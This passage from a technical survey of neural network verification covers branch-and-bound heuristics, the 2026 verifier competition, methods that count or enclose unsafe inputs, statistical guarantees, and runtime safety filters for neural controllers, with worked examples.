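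The method finds the suspect input by minimizing a linear lower bound on the safety margin. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the bound smallest, so the result is always a corner of the input box. This takes almost no computation, but the triangle's worst point may be elsewhere. In the two-neuron network, the only corners are −1 and 1. The upper lines are exact there, so every score would be zero and the scores would give no basis for a choice. With many inputs, a corner of the box usually falls inside a neuron's range, so the problem is less severe.

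The experiments compare the method with two established rules. BaBSR estimates the benefit of each split from information the verifier already has, and FSB tries out promising splits and measures the improvement. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Network | BaBSR | New method | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
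| MNIST ConvBig | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

On average, the new method was about 28% faster than BaBSR on two networks, and 23% and 13% slower on the other two. FSB had the lowest average time on three of the four. Li and colleagues claim a significant reduction in verification time, which seems too strong given these averages. The method's median time was at least as good as BaBSR's on all four networks, but a few hard questions raised its averages.

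It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the spurious violation. When Li and colleagues measured each neuron's error at the centre of its domain instead, the average number of branches rose only from 8 to 11 on the Deep network, but from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one.

### Making several splits at once

Ren and colleagues keep an existing rule for choosing neurons and try to save time by computing fewer bounds. Suppose the enclosure misses the specification by 10 units at the start and by 6 after two splits. If each further split narrows the gap by 2 units, the proof should succeed after five. Their tool, BMINER, therefore jumps to five splits without computing bounds for three and four. If the proof succeeds, BMINER checks whether fewer splits would have been enough. It must then still handle the other side of every split it made.

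The jump works best if the bound never gets worse after a split. α,β-CROWN doesn't guarantee this, since it readjusts its slopes after each split. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never worsened along 97–99% of the paths on four networks and 72% on a fifth.

On 500 questions about image classifiers, this version of BMINER took 17–29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. At best it took 44.7% less time, and at worst 16.7% more, because it had jumped too far and had to go back. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it settled 385 questions, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN. These gains are useful but far too small to overcome exponential growth.

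In the same experiments, which tool did better depended on whether the goal was to find counterexamples or complete proofs. Oliva, a branch-and-bound tool that first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, found 44 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found seven. But Oliva completed only 284 proofs, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

Discarding parts of subproblems may save more time. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN developers describe a new technique, Clip-and-Verify, that removes regions where no violation is possible and tightens the bounds on the rest. They say it cut the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

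### A complete sequence: NNV

NNV, the star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University, refines in a different way. It keeps the question whole and moves to a more precise method each time the last one fails. Its developers' account in both competition reports gives this order:

1. Simulation. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of inputs and stops if it finds a counterexample.
2. A relaxed enclosure. It computes a fast, loose version of the approximate star set.
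3. A tighter enclosure. It computes a more precise star set, using zonotopes first to reduce the work.
4. Exact analysis. Where the network allows it, NNV splits the stars and computes the exact reachable set.

NNV stops when a stage settles the question or time runs out. The developers adapt the sequence to the problem, so they may start with exact analysis for a small network. For some very large networks, they use the sampling mode described earlier instead.

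For the two-neuron network, simulation would probably settle the limit of 0.4, and an enclosure with full triangles would settle 0.8. A limit of 0.6 would need exact analysis, which proves it using the three linear pieces. On a ReLU network, then, the sequence always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, but each stage analyses all of X again, including the parts that an earlier stage could have proved safe.

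The sequence did well on ACAS Xu in 2026, where NNV settled 177 of the 186 questions. On the SAT ReLU set, which encodes logical formulas as networks, NNV refuted all 50 false properties but proved none of the 50 true ones. Four tools built around branch and bound settled all 100 properties.

### How the tools compare

The 2026 competition is the best available test of this approach. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 test sets with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with or without a graphics processor. Whoever proposed a test set also chose its time limits.

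A wrong verdict loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. The best tool on each test set scores 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so every set counts equally, whether it has 12 questions or 1,080. Tools get no extra points for speed.

The organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. They run each proposed input through a fixed version of the network software, and the input has to lie exactly within X. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the input keeps its points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

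| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

The top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both combine fast linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. α,β-CROWN has now won six years in a row. In 2025, when seven tools completed a smaller competition under the same scoring, it finished ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and NNV.

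SuperSimple, which uses only a gradient search and a good enclosure, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but just 27% as many proofs. So refinement mostly adds proofs. The next table compares the two tools on selected test sets, with percentages for α,β-CROWN.

| Test set | Questions | SuperSimple: proved | SuperSimple: refuted | α,β-CROWN: proved | α,β-CROWN: refuted | α,β-CROWN: undecided |
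|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 38 | 139 (75%) | 47 (25%) | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 161 | 662 | 418 (39%) | 662 (61%) | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 120 | 29 | 121 (81%) | 29 (19%) | 0 |
| CORA (images) | 180 | 21 | 126 | 25 (14%) | 127 (71%) | 28 (16%) |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 200 | 0 | 33 | 127 (64%) | 33 (17%) | 40 (20%) |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 200 | 0 | 35 | 139 (70%) | 38 (19%) | 23 (12%) |
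| Challenging Certified Training (images) | 60 | 0 | 11 | 27 (45%) | 11 (18%) | 22 (37%) |

On MalBeWare, refinement added only one proof, so anyone with a similar network could do without it. On ACAS Xu and safeNLP, it left no case undecided. The contrast on the last three sets is harder to interpret because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and may have been too slow for those networks.

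Some of the remaining difficulty has little to do with what a network computes. For the Relusplitter test set, the designers rewrote networks to have more unstable neurons without changing any output. For example, a neuron that always passes on a value z between 1 and 3 can be replaced by ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, which always equals z but introduces two unstable neurons where there were none. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 questions in this set, while PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52.

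The rankings warrant some caution because the teams propose many of the test sets, vote on which ones count in the main track, and can tune their tools to each set. A proof also goes unchallenged unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of vision transformers, the tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may use a much better method for these networks, or it may have a bug, and the scoring can't show which.

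Competition questions are also not a random sample of what engineers might ask. The Challenging Certified Training set deliberately includes many hard ones. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about the set's six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 questions (5%) timed out. The share that timed out ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks, even though he had trained all six with a method meant to make them easier to verify.

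## The case for measuring how much is unsafe

An engineer learns nothing new about the network when verification times out. If verification ends in a refutation, they have one bad input but don't know whether it is a rare exception or one of many. Some researchers argue that in both cases the useful question is what share of the inputs is unsafe and where those inputs lie. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this share the violation rate. For the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) with an output limit of 0.4, the unsafe inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the violation rate over X = [−1, 1] is 10%.

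A developer can use the rate to choose between two networks that both fail a property. Marzari and colleagues also suggest lowering the rate during training. Some methods prove bounds on the rate or on the location of the unsafe inputs. Others estimate them from random samples, with a stated chance of being wrong.

### Exact counting

To compute the exact rate, Marzari and colleagues run a complete verifier twice on each region of X, once to search for an unsafe input and once to search for a safe one. If the verifier proves that the region contains no unsafe inputs or no safe inputs, the region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, respectively. Otherwise, they halve the region and repeat both searches on each half.

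In the example, five rounds of halving prove that everything from 0.4375 to 0.5625 is unsafe, which is 6.25% of X. Two short pieces, around 0.4 and 0.6, remain undecided and make up another 6.25%, so the rate is between 6.25% and 12.5%. More rounds would narrow this range but never close it, because no cut falls exactly on 0.4 or 0.6. Marzari and colleagues ensure that the process ends by allowing only inputs with a fixed number of decimal places, which leaves finitely many to count.

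Exact counting is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where each proposed solution is easy to check. The proof reuses the construction that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. The formula in the section on exact sets has 10 solutions among its 16 combinations of true and false, and its network has exactly 10 counterexamples, one for each solution. A fast program for counting unsafe inputs could therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, which is thought to be harder than finding one. (This one-to-one match needs the repaired version of the construction.)

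Even a rough count of the unsafe inputs is hard to guarantee. An estimate that is always within a factor of ten of the true count is zero exactly when the true count is zero, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding whether the network is safe.

Marzari and colleagues therefore offer a randomised method, CountingProVe. It cuts X in two near the median of some sampled unsafe inputs, keeps one part at random, and repeats until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ. On average this gives the true count, because each part is equally likely to be kept. A single run can be much too high, so the method divides each result by 2^β and reports the lowest of t runs. A non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so each divided result is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest is too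 high only if all t are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt), or about 0.1% with β = 1 and ten runs.

The result is a lower bound on the violation rate, which is enough to reject a network. To accept one, the engineer needs an upper bound, which they can get by counting the safe inputs the same way.

### Enclosing the unsafe inputs

Preimage methods describe where the unsafe inputs are instead of counting them. If a verifier encloses the preimage of the unsafe set U, every input in X outside the enclosure is safe.

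*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) does this with the INVPROP algorithm, which replaces the ReLUs with triangles and bounds the smallest and largest x that could produce an unsafe output. For networks with several inputs, it bounds weighted sums of the inputs, and each bound rules out part of X.

In the example, the triangles give f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5). The right-hand side is at least 0.4 only for x between −0.2 and 0.73, so all unsafe inputs lie there. INVPROP then recomputes the neurons' triangles for this range alone. The triangles shrink, so the next round gives a tighter enclosure.

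| Round | Enclosure of the unsafe inputs | Share of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.2, 0.73] | 47% |
| 2 | [0.31, 0.62] | 16% |
| 3 | [0.4, 0.6] | 10% |

By the third round the first neuron is always on, so it no longer needs a triangle, and the enclosure is exact.

In an ordinary verifier, the bounds on a neuron depend only on the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, so the bounds on all layers depend on one another, and the work of refining them grows with the square of the network's depth.

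The method avoids linear programs by giving the output condition a weight γ. For any unsafe input, 0.4 − f(x) is negative, so x is at least x + γ(0.4 − f(x)) for every non-negative γ. With γ = 2 and the triangle bound on f, that expression is at least −0.2 + 4·max(0, x − 0.5), so no unsafe input lies below −0.2. The program adjusts γ the way α,β-CROWN adjusts β.

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a controller that moves an object along a line. They enclosed the positions and speeds from which the object would hit an obstacle ten steps later. The enclosure had 1.46 times the area of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and produced an enclosure with about 4,000 times the true area. On a model of a drone with six state variables, INVPROP's enclosure was far smaller than the earlier method's. The paper's text gives a factor of 257,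 but the volumes in its table imply about 2,570.

Each INVPROP enclosure is convex, so it fits badly when the true set has dents or separate parts. For a small classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs, the enclosure of the inputs it treated as familiar was 4.39 times too large. Splitting the input space into four and enclosing each part reduced this factor to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. An exact encoding of the ReLUs without splitting took 26 minutes and reduced it only to 1.47, because the result still had to be convex.

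The same algorithm can help with ordinary proofs, since a network is safe if the enclosure of its unsafe inputs is empty. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154 out of 200 on four classifiers of digits, and from 48 to 54 out of 116 hard questions about an object detector with 167,000 neurons. These gains are much smaller than those on the control problems.

### Building up the safe inputs from inside

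*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates a preimage from both sides. It computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output over a region. An input is certainly safe if the upper bound at that input is within the limit, and certainly unsafe if the lower bound is over the limit. Because the bounds are linear, the certified inputs in each region form a polytope (a bounded polyhedron).

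The best bound for this purpose differs from the best bound for an ordinary proof. In the example, a slope of 1/4 for the second neuron gives the upper bound 0.75, which was the best for proving the limit of 0.8. Under the limit of 0.4 it certifies no input at all. A slope of 0 gives the bound 0.5 + 0.5x, which is worse at its highest point but proves that every input up to −0.2 is safe. PREMAP therefore adjusts the slopes to make the certified region as large as possible. It then splits regions to recover what a single linear bound loses:

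| Splits | Inputs certified safe | Share of X |
|---|---|---|
| none | [−1, −0.2] | 40% |
| at 0 | [−1, 0.4] | 70% |
| at 0 and 0.5 | [−1, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] | 90% |

PREMAP can stop at any point and still return a valid result. It splits either inputs or neurons, and always refines the region with the largest gap between the approximation and the true preimage next. It estimates that gap by random sampling, which affects only the order in which it refines regions. However, proving a percentage requires the exact volume of the polytopes, which takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

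A typical claim to prove is that at least 90% of inputs are safe. An outer approximation of the unsafe inputs can support such a claim. For example, INVPROP's first enclosure of the unsafe inputs covers 47% of X, so at least 53% of the inputs are safe. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outer approximation of the safe inputs can't prove this kind of claim, since it may include unsafe ones.

Zhang and colleagues report two improvements over their earlier version of PREMAP. A better rule for choosing which input to split reached the same precision in about half the time. On a handwritten-digit task, properly accounting for neuron splits in the bounds improved precision by up to 58.6%.

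### What a clean sample proves

Random testing can still give an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on how unsafe a network is. If the violation rate is v, the chance that n independent samples all pass is (1 − v)ⁿ, which is below δ whenever v is above 1 − δ^(1/n). So if all n samples pass, a tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the violation rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n).

| Clean samples | Highest violation rate, with 99% confidence |
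|---|---|
| 20 | 21% |
| 459 | 1% |
| 4,603 | 0.1% |
| 4.6 million | 1 in a million |

In the example, a test of 20 random inputs would miss the unsafe ones about 12% of the time. The tester would then be right to conclude that the unsafe rate is below 21%, since it is actually 10%, but wrong to conclude that the network is safe.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or its number of inputs. It takes 459 clean samples to reach the 1% bound whether the network has one input or 150,000.

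### Listing safe regions by sampling

Sampling over the whole of X estimates the fraction of inputs with unsafe outputs but doesn't show where those inputs are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) locates them by sampling inside boxes. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 inputs from a box. If all the outputs are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes become too small.

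A box in which more than 0.5% of the inputs are unsafe would pass this test with probability below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 listed boxes, the chance that any of them is that bad is below 0.1%.

| Network | Safe boxes | Share of X in them | Time | Share found by another method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test network, 2 inputs | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact count) | 234 min |
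| Second test network, 2 inputs | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact count) | 196 min |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (1 million samples) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property 2 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (1 million samples) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3, property 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (1 million samples) | 0.5 s |

A refutation doesn't measure how many inputs violate a property. Reluplex refuted the ACAS Xu property in the fourth row on nearly every network the property covers, but on network 2.1 only about 0.75% of the inputs violate it.

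For network 3.3, Marzari and colleagues write that ε-ProVe finds the whole input set safe, with no violations. The sampling supports only the weaker claim that at most 0.5% of inputs are unsafe. The proof that no inputs are unsafe came from VeriNet, a conventional verifier they used as a check.

ε-ProVe also comes with a theorem that it finds most of the safe area, if that area isn't too scattered. The theorem requires the smallest box to be a larger share of X than the permitted share of violations, here 0.5%. The experiments allowed up to 18 halvings, which gives boxes of about four millionths of X, so this second guarantee doesn't seem to cover them. The guarantee about the listed boxes is unaffected.

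### Conformal prediction for large networks

NNV uses sampling for networks that its star sets can't handle. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical method for building a set that will probably contain the next output. The program draws m inputs from a chosen distribution, runs the network on them, and scores each output by its distance from a central value. It then sorts the scores and uses the ℓ-th smallest as the radius of the set.

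The set contains the outputs of at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from the same distribution, with a confidence that is the probability, over the random choice of the m samples, that this holds. If the radius is large enough to include every sample, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same formula as for clean samples. The guarantee quoted earlier for TinyYOLO, 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence, requires at least 6,905 samples.

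Some papers merge the two levels into one average. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives a safety probability of at least (N − k)/(N + 1) when k of N sampled states are outliers. With 459 sampled states and no outliers, this is 99.8%, higher than the 99% in the table above. However, it is an average over lucky and unlucky samples, so it is a weaker guarantee for the particular sample a tester has drawn.

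*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. If each pixel had a separate guarantee, being 99% sure of 10,000 pixels at once would require 99.9999% for each. Conformal prediction avoids this by treating the whole output as one object, but a simple box around so many values is very loose.

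An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one. NNV enclosed the small network's outputs, and the program widened that enclosure by the sampled difference between the two networks. This version failed when Hashemi and colleagues let the whole image vary, because NNV ran out of time or memory. They replaced the small network with a "clipping block", which confines the large network's output to a convex shape drawn around sampled outputs. The shape is known in advance, so NNV doesn't have to compute it, and the program only has to allow for how far new outputs fall outside it. Hashemi and colleagues report much tighter results on street scenes and medical images.

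### Adversaries and changed conditions

A low violation rate holds only for the distribution the samples came from. In the example, the rate is 10% if inputs are spread evenly over X. If the deployed system mostly receives inputs between 0.35 and 0.65, the rate rises to 67%. But if no input becomes more than K times as likely as before, the rate can grow by at most a factor of K.

No such factor exists for an adversary, who can pick a single input. Suppose a classifier fails only when 50 particular pixels are all in the brightest tenth of their range. Random sampling would hit this combination about once in 10⁵⁰ tries, but an attacker who knows the network can set those pixels directly. Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as robust if no allowed perturbation changes its label, and they describe the perturbations as adversarial. However, their guarantee covers perturbations drawn at random,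 which is a much weaker claim than covering every allowed perturbation.

This objection doesn't apply to the regions that INVPROP and PREMAP certify. An input in a certified region is safe however it was chosen, and an engineer can recalculate the rate whenever the distribution changes.

People usually defend statistical guarantees by saying that large systems leave no alternative. Hashemi and colleagues say that deterministic verifiers don't scale to segmentation networks. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, make a similar point about neural controllers with many state variables or long time horizons, and use conformal prediction for theirs. This is a fair reason to accept a statistical guarantee against random faults, but it doesn't make the guarantee any stronger against an attacker. The argument is also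 weak for small networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the 2026 competition, so statistical guarantees aren't the only option there.

Sampling can also be combined with proof. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark the states from which a vehicle will stay safe. They use random samples to map the regions where the network is wrong, check that each state they take from those regions is a real error, and retrain the network on those states. The sampling replaces a gradient search, which can miss some of these regions. When sampling finds no more errors, a conventional verifier checks the network, and the final guarantee comes from that check. This method shortened certification on all the control problems they tried and generally enlarged the certified region.

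## The case for checking each output while the system runs

A proof made before deployment has to cover every output that the network could produce on X, whereas a check made while the system runs only has to cover the output the network has just produced, which is usually much easier. Some engineers therefore put a small program between the network and the machine instead of trying to prove the network safe. The program tests each output against a certified safe set S⁻ and replaces any output that falls outside it. If the replacements are always safe, the system is safe whatever the network outputs.

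The argument works for a network of any size, because a test that needs only a few multiplications for a network of 300 neurons needs no more for one of 300 million.

Runtime checking is older than its use on neural networks. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his co-workers developed in the 1990s, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A switch hands control to a simple, verified controller whenever the complex one is about to take the machine outside the region where the simple one can keep it safe.

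### A car and an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from a stationary obstacle. Every half second, a network commands an acceleration u, in metres per second squared. The command is safe if the car can still stop before the obstacle after following it for half a second.

In that half second the car covers 20 × 0.5 + u × 0.5²/2 = 10 + 0.125u metres and reaches a speed of 20 + 0.5u. Braking at a rate of b from that speed takes (20 + 0.5u)²/2b metres, so the command is safe if

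10 + 0.125u + (20 + 0.5u)²/2b ≤ 45.

If the brakes achieve 6 metres per second squared, this simplifies to 0.25u² + 21.5u ≤ 20, and u is safe up to about 0.92. If the manufacturer guarantees only 5.8, the condition becomes 0.25u² + 21.45u ≤ 6, which holds up to about 0.279. The designer rounds this down to 0.27, because rounding up could add unsafe commands to the set. The certified commands then run from −5.8 (full braking) to 0.27.

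| Command u | Distance needed if the brakes achieve 6 | Distance needed if they achieve 5.8 | Certified? | Safe with brakes of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43.7 m | 44.9 m | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 44.4 m | 45.6 m | no | yes |
| 1.5 | 46.1 m | 47.3 m | no | no |

The test rejects a command of 0.6, although the car would stop about 60 centimetres short of the obstacle. The program can't distinguish this false alarm from the real danger at 1.5, because its only information is what the manufacturer guarantees.

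Uncertainty about the car's motion shrinks the certified range further. If the car follows commands only to within 0.1, the program has to test every value from u − 0.1 to u + 0.1, and the limit drops to 0.17. The program encloses the states the car might reach after one command and checks that all of them are safe. A proof about the whole network uses the same logic on a much larger scale.

### What to do with a rejected command

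Much of the research on these checks concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. A check lets the network learn on a real machine without causing accidents. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found 47 papers that offer hard guarantees during both training and use, and sorted their methods into replacement, projection and masking.

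In replacement, the program discards the rejected command and uses a certified one instead. The substitute can come from a backup controller, which in the car would brake at 5.8, or the program can pick a certified command at random. In an early version from 2018, the network ranks several options and the program carries out the highest-ranked one that passes.

Projection replaces the network's command with the closest certified one. For the car, it changes a command of 0.6 to 0.27. The false alarm is then almost harmless, because half a second later the car is travelling at 20.1 metres per second instead of 20.3. Full braking would have slowed it to 17.1.

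Masking limits the network's options before it chooses, which is simple when there are only a few. Suppose the network would brake fully with probability 20%, hold its speed with 30% and accelerate at 1.5 with 50%. The program removes acceleration and rescales the other two probabilities to 40% and 60%.

Masking a continuous range is harder. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the network's whole range of commands into a certified range with the same centre. If the car's network can command anything from −5.8 to 3, the centre is −1.4, and the largest certified range around it runs from −3.07 to 0.27. A request for full braking would then become −3.07, even though full braking is certified. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too conservative and suggest more flexible shapes as future work.

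### Why a backup must exist at every step

A program that checked only for a collision in the next half second would approve commands that leave the car unable to stop in time. In the terms used earlier, those commands lead to states that are allowed but not safe.

The test in the example avoids this trap because it passes a command only if the car can still stop afterwards. Full braking will therefore be a certified choice at the next step, half a second later. If the network's next command passes too, full braking is again available at the following step, and if it fails, the car brakes. The guarantee therefore holds at every step, as long as the car starts in a state from which it can stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5.8 metres per second squared, the car must start at least 34.5 metres from the obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version by induction.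 All three responses depend on this guarantee, because substitution, projection and masking each need at least one certified command.

For systems without an obvious backup, a predictive filter can compute one at each step. It searches for a sequence of commands that begins close to the network's choice and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. If it finds one, the system carries out the first command. If the search fails at the next step, the system follows the rest of the previous sequence.

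A complete guarantee of safety is impossible, because no backup can stop another driver from hitting a stationary car. Designers therefore often guarantee only that their own vehicle won't cause a collision.

Even when a backup exists, the set of certified commands can be very small. After projection to 0.27, the car is 34.97 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20.135 metres per second. The only certified commands are now between −5.8 and −5.79, so the car has to brake almost as hard as it can. If it had braked at once, it would be 35.7 metres away, travelling at 17.1 metres per second, and could accelerate at up to 1.2. Projection changes the network's output as little as possible at one step, but it can make an intervention at the next step much more likely.

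### Replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested the responses on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady in a vertical plane. They trained networks ten times with each of five learning algorithms. The table shows results from 30 test flights of the drone for the three algorithms that produce continuous commands, including the continuous version of PPO. A reward closer to zero is better, and the percentages are the share of steps at which the program changed the command.

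| Response | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Random certified command | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Backup controller | −0.27 (27%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| No check | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

None of the checked networks violated the safety limits, while the unchecked ones had violation rates of 94–96%. With SAC, projection changed ten times as many commands as random replacement and earned a lower reward. Krasowski and colleagues observed that, as in the car example, a projected command leaves the system at the edge of its safe region with few certified commands. They also found that small rounding errors at the edge could leave the projection with no solution. They don't recommend projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation.

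The ranking is less clear than that advice suggests. With PPO, random replacement did worse than projection. Masking had the highest reward with TD3 (−0.16) and the lowest with PPO (−0.43).

The training method can matter more than how the system responds to an output outside the certified set. When the network was penalized each time the program intervened, it often learned to stay within the set. With a version of PPO that chooses from a fixed list of commands, the penalty reduced the backup controller's share of steps from 41% to 1% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19.

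That version of PPO is also the best argument against using a check. Without one, it had a reward of −0.11 and no violations in 30 test flights, which equals the best result with a check. But unchecked networks did violate the limits during training, and 30 flights are weak evidence about the next thousand. The check provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well training went.

Both tasks are small, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the drone. In this implementation, converting the safe region into a form the program can test takes too much computation for systems with many more state variables.

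### Intervening before the edge

A driver who waits until the last safe moment to brake for a wall stops in time, but abruptly. A control barrier function allows earlier and gentler corrections. It assigns each state a safety margin h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. It also limits how fast h may shrink.

Finding a valid barrier function is usually the hard part. The function h must be positive in safe states, and from every such state some permitted command must also satisfy the limit on how fast h falls. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds h from a control invariant set, in which some permitted command always keeps the system inside. Engineers already have good methods for computing such sets when the system is linear. The margin h is 1 minus the factor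 by which the set would have to be scaled for the state to lie on its edge.

Take a cart that must stay within 10 metres of the middle of a track and can move up to 3 metres per step. Its margin at position x is h = 1 − |x|/10, which is 0.4 at 6 metres. The filter requires each new margin to be at least (1 − s) times the old one, where the designer chooses s between 0 and 1. If the network keeps asking to move 3 metres outwards, the cart's position changes as follows:

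| Setting s | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

With s = 1, the filter intervenes only to stop the cart from crossing the edge. Lower values of s slow the cart earlier, so the filter overrides more safe commands. The projection is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

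The same function can bring a system back if a disturbance pushes it out of the set. At 12 metres the cart's margin is −0.2, and with s = 0.5 the filter must halve the shortfall at every step, bringing the cart to 11 metres, then 10.5, and so on. An ordinary set-based check has no rule for a system that is already outside the set. The recovery guarantee holds only within a larger set, where the designer has shown that the system can be controlled despite some disturbance.

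Wabersich and colleagues ran their filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The slowest calculation took about 28 microseconds, so a check of this kind can run fast enough for even very fast machines. Their method covers only linear systems with convex constraints. For nonlinear systems, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a general way to compute safe regions, becomes impractical beyond about four to six state variables.

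### Proving in advance that the check will never fail

A run-time check needs a rule for deciding whether a command is certified. An ordinary verifier can use the same rule as its specification. If the verifier proves that the network's commands satisfy the rule in every relevant state, the run-time check would never reject a command, so the designer can leave the check out.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents a method called VerSAILLE. It begins with a control envelope, which describes the commands a controller may give in each state. An engineer proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that tests individual commands. VerSAILLE then uses a verifier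 to search for any state in which the network's command violates the formula.

For the braking car, the envelope would allow full braking at any time and any other command that still lets the car stop with a braking deceleration of 5.8. The network needs to be checked only in states where the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/11.6, where v is the speed, because a car that obeys the envelope never leaves these states. If the network's commands pass the test in all of them, the car will never hit the obstacle, however long the journey. Tools that follow the car's motion step by step usually give guarantees for only a few seconds.

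The formula contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic. It encloses each curve between straight lines, divides the problem into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle, and checks any apparent counterexample against the original curve. For one set of aircraft networks, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries for the verifier, whereas simply expanding the formula would have produced up to 39 trillion.

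Those networks advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for an intruder in level flight, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict", as earlier work had done. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For example, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, one network advised the pilot to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. Each unsafe network had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions, and listing them all took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network.

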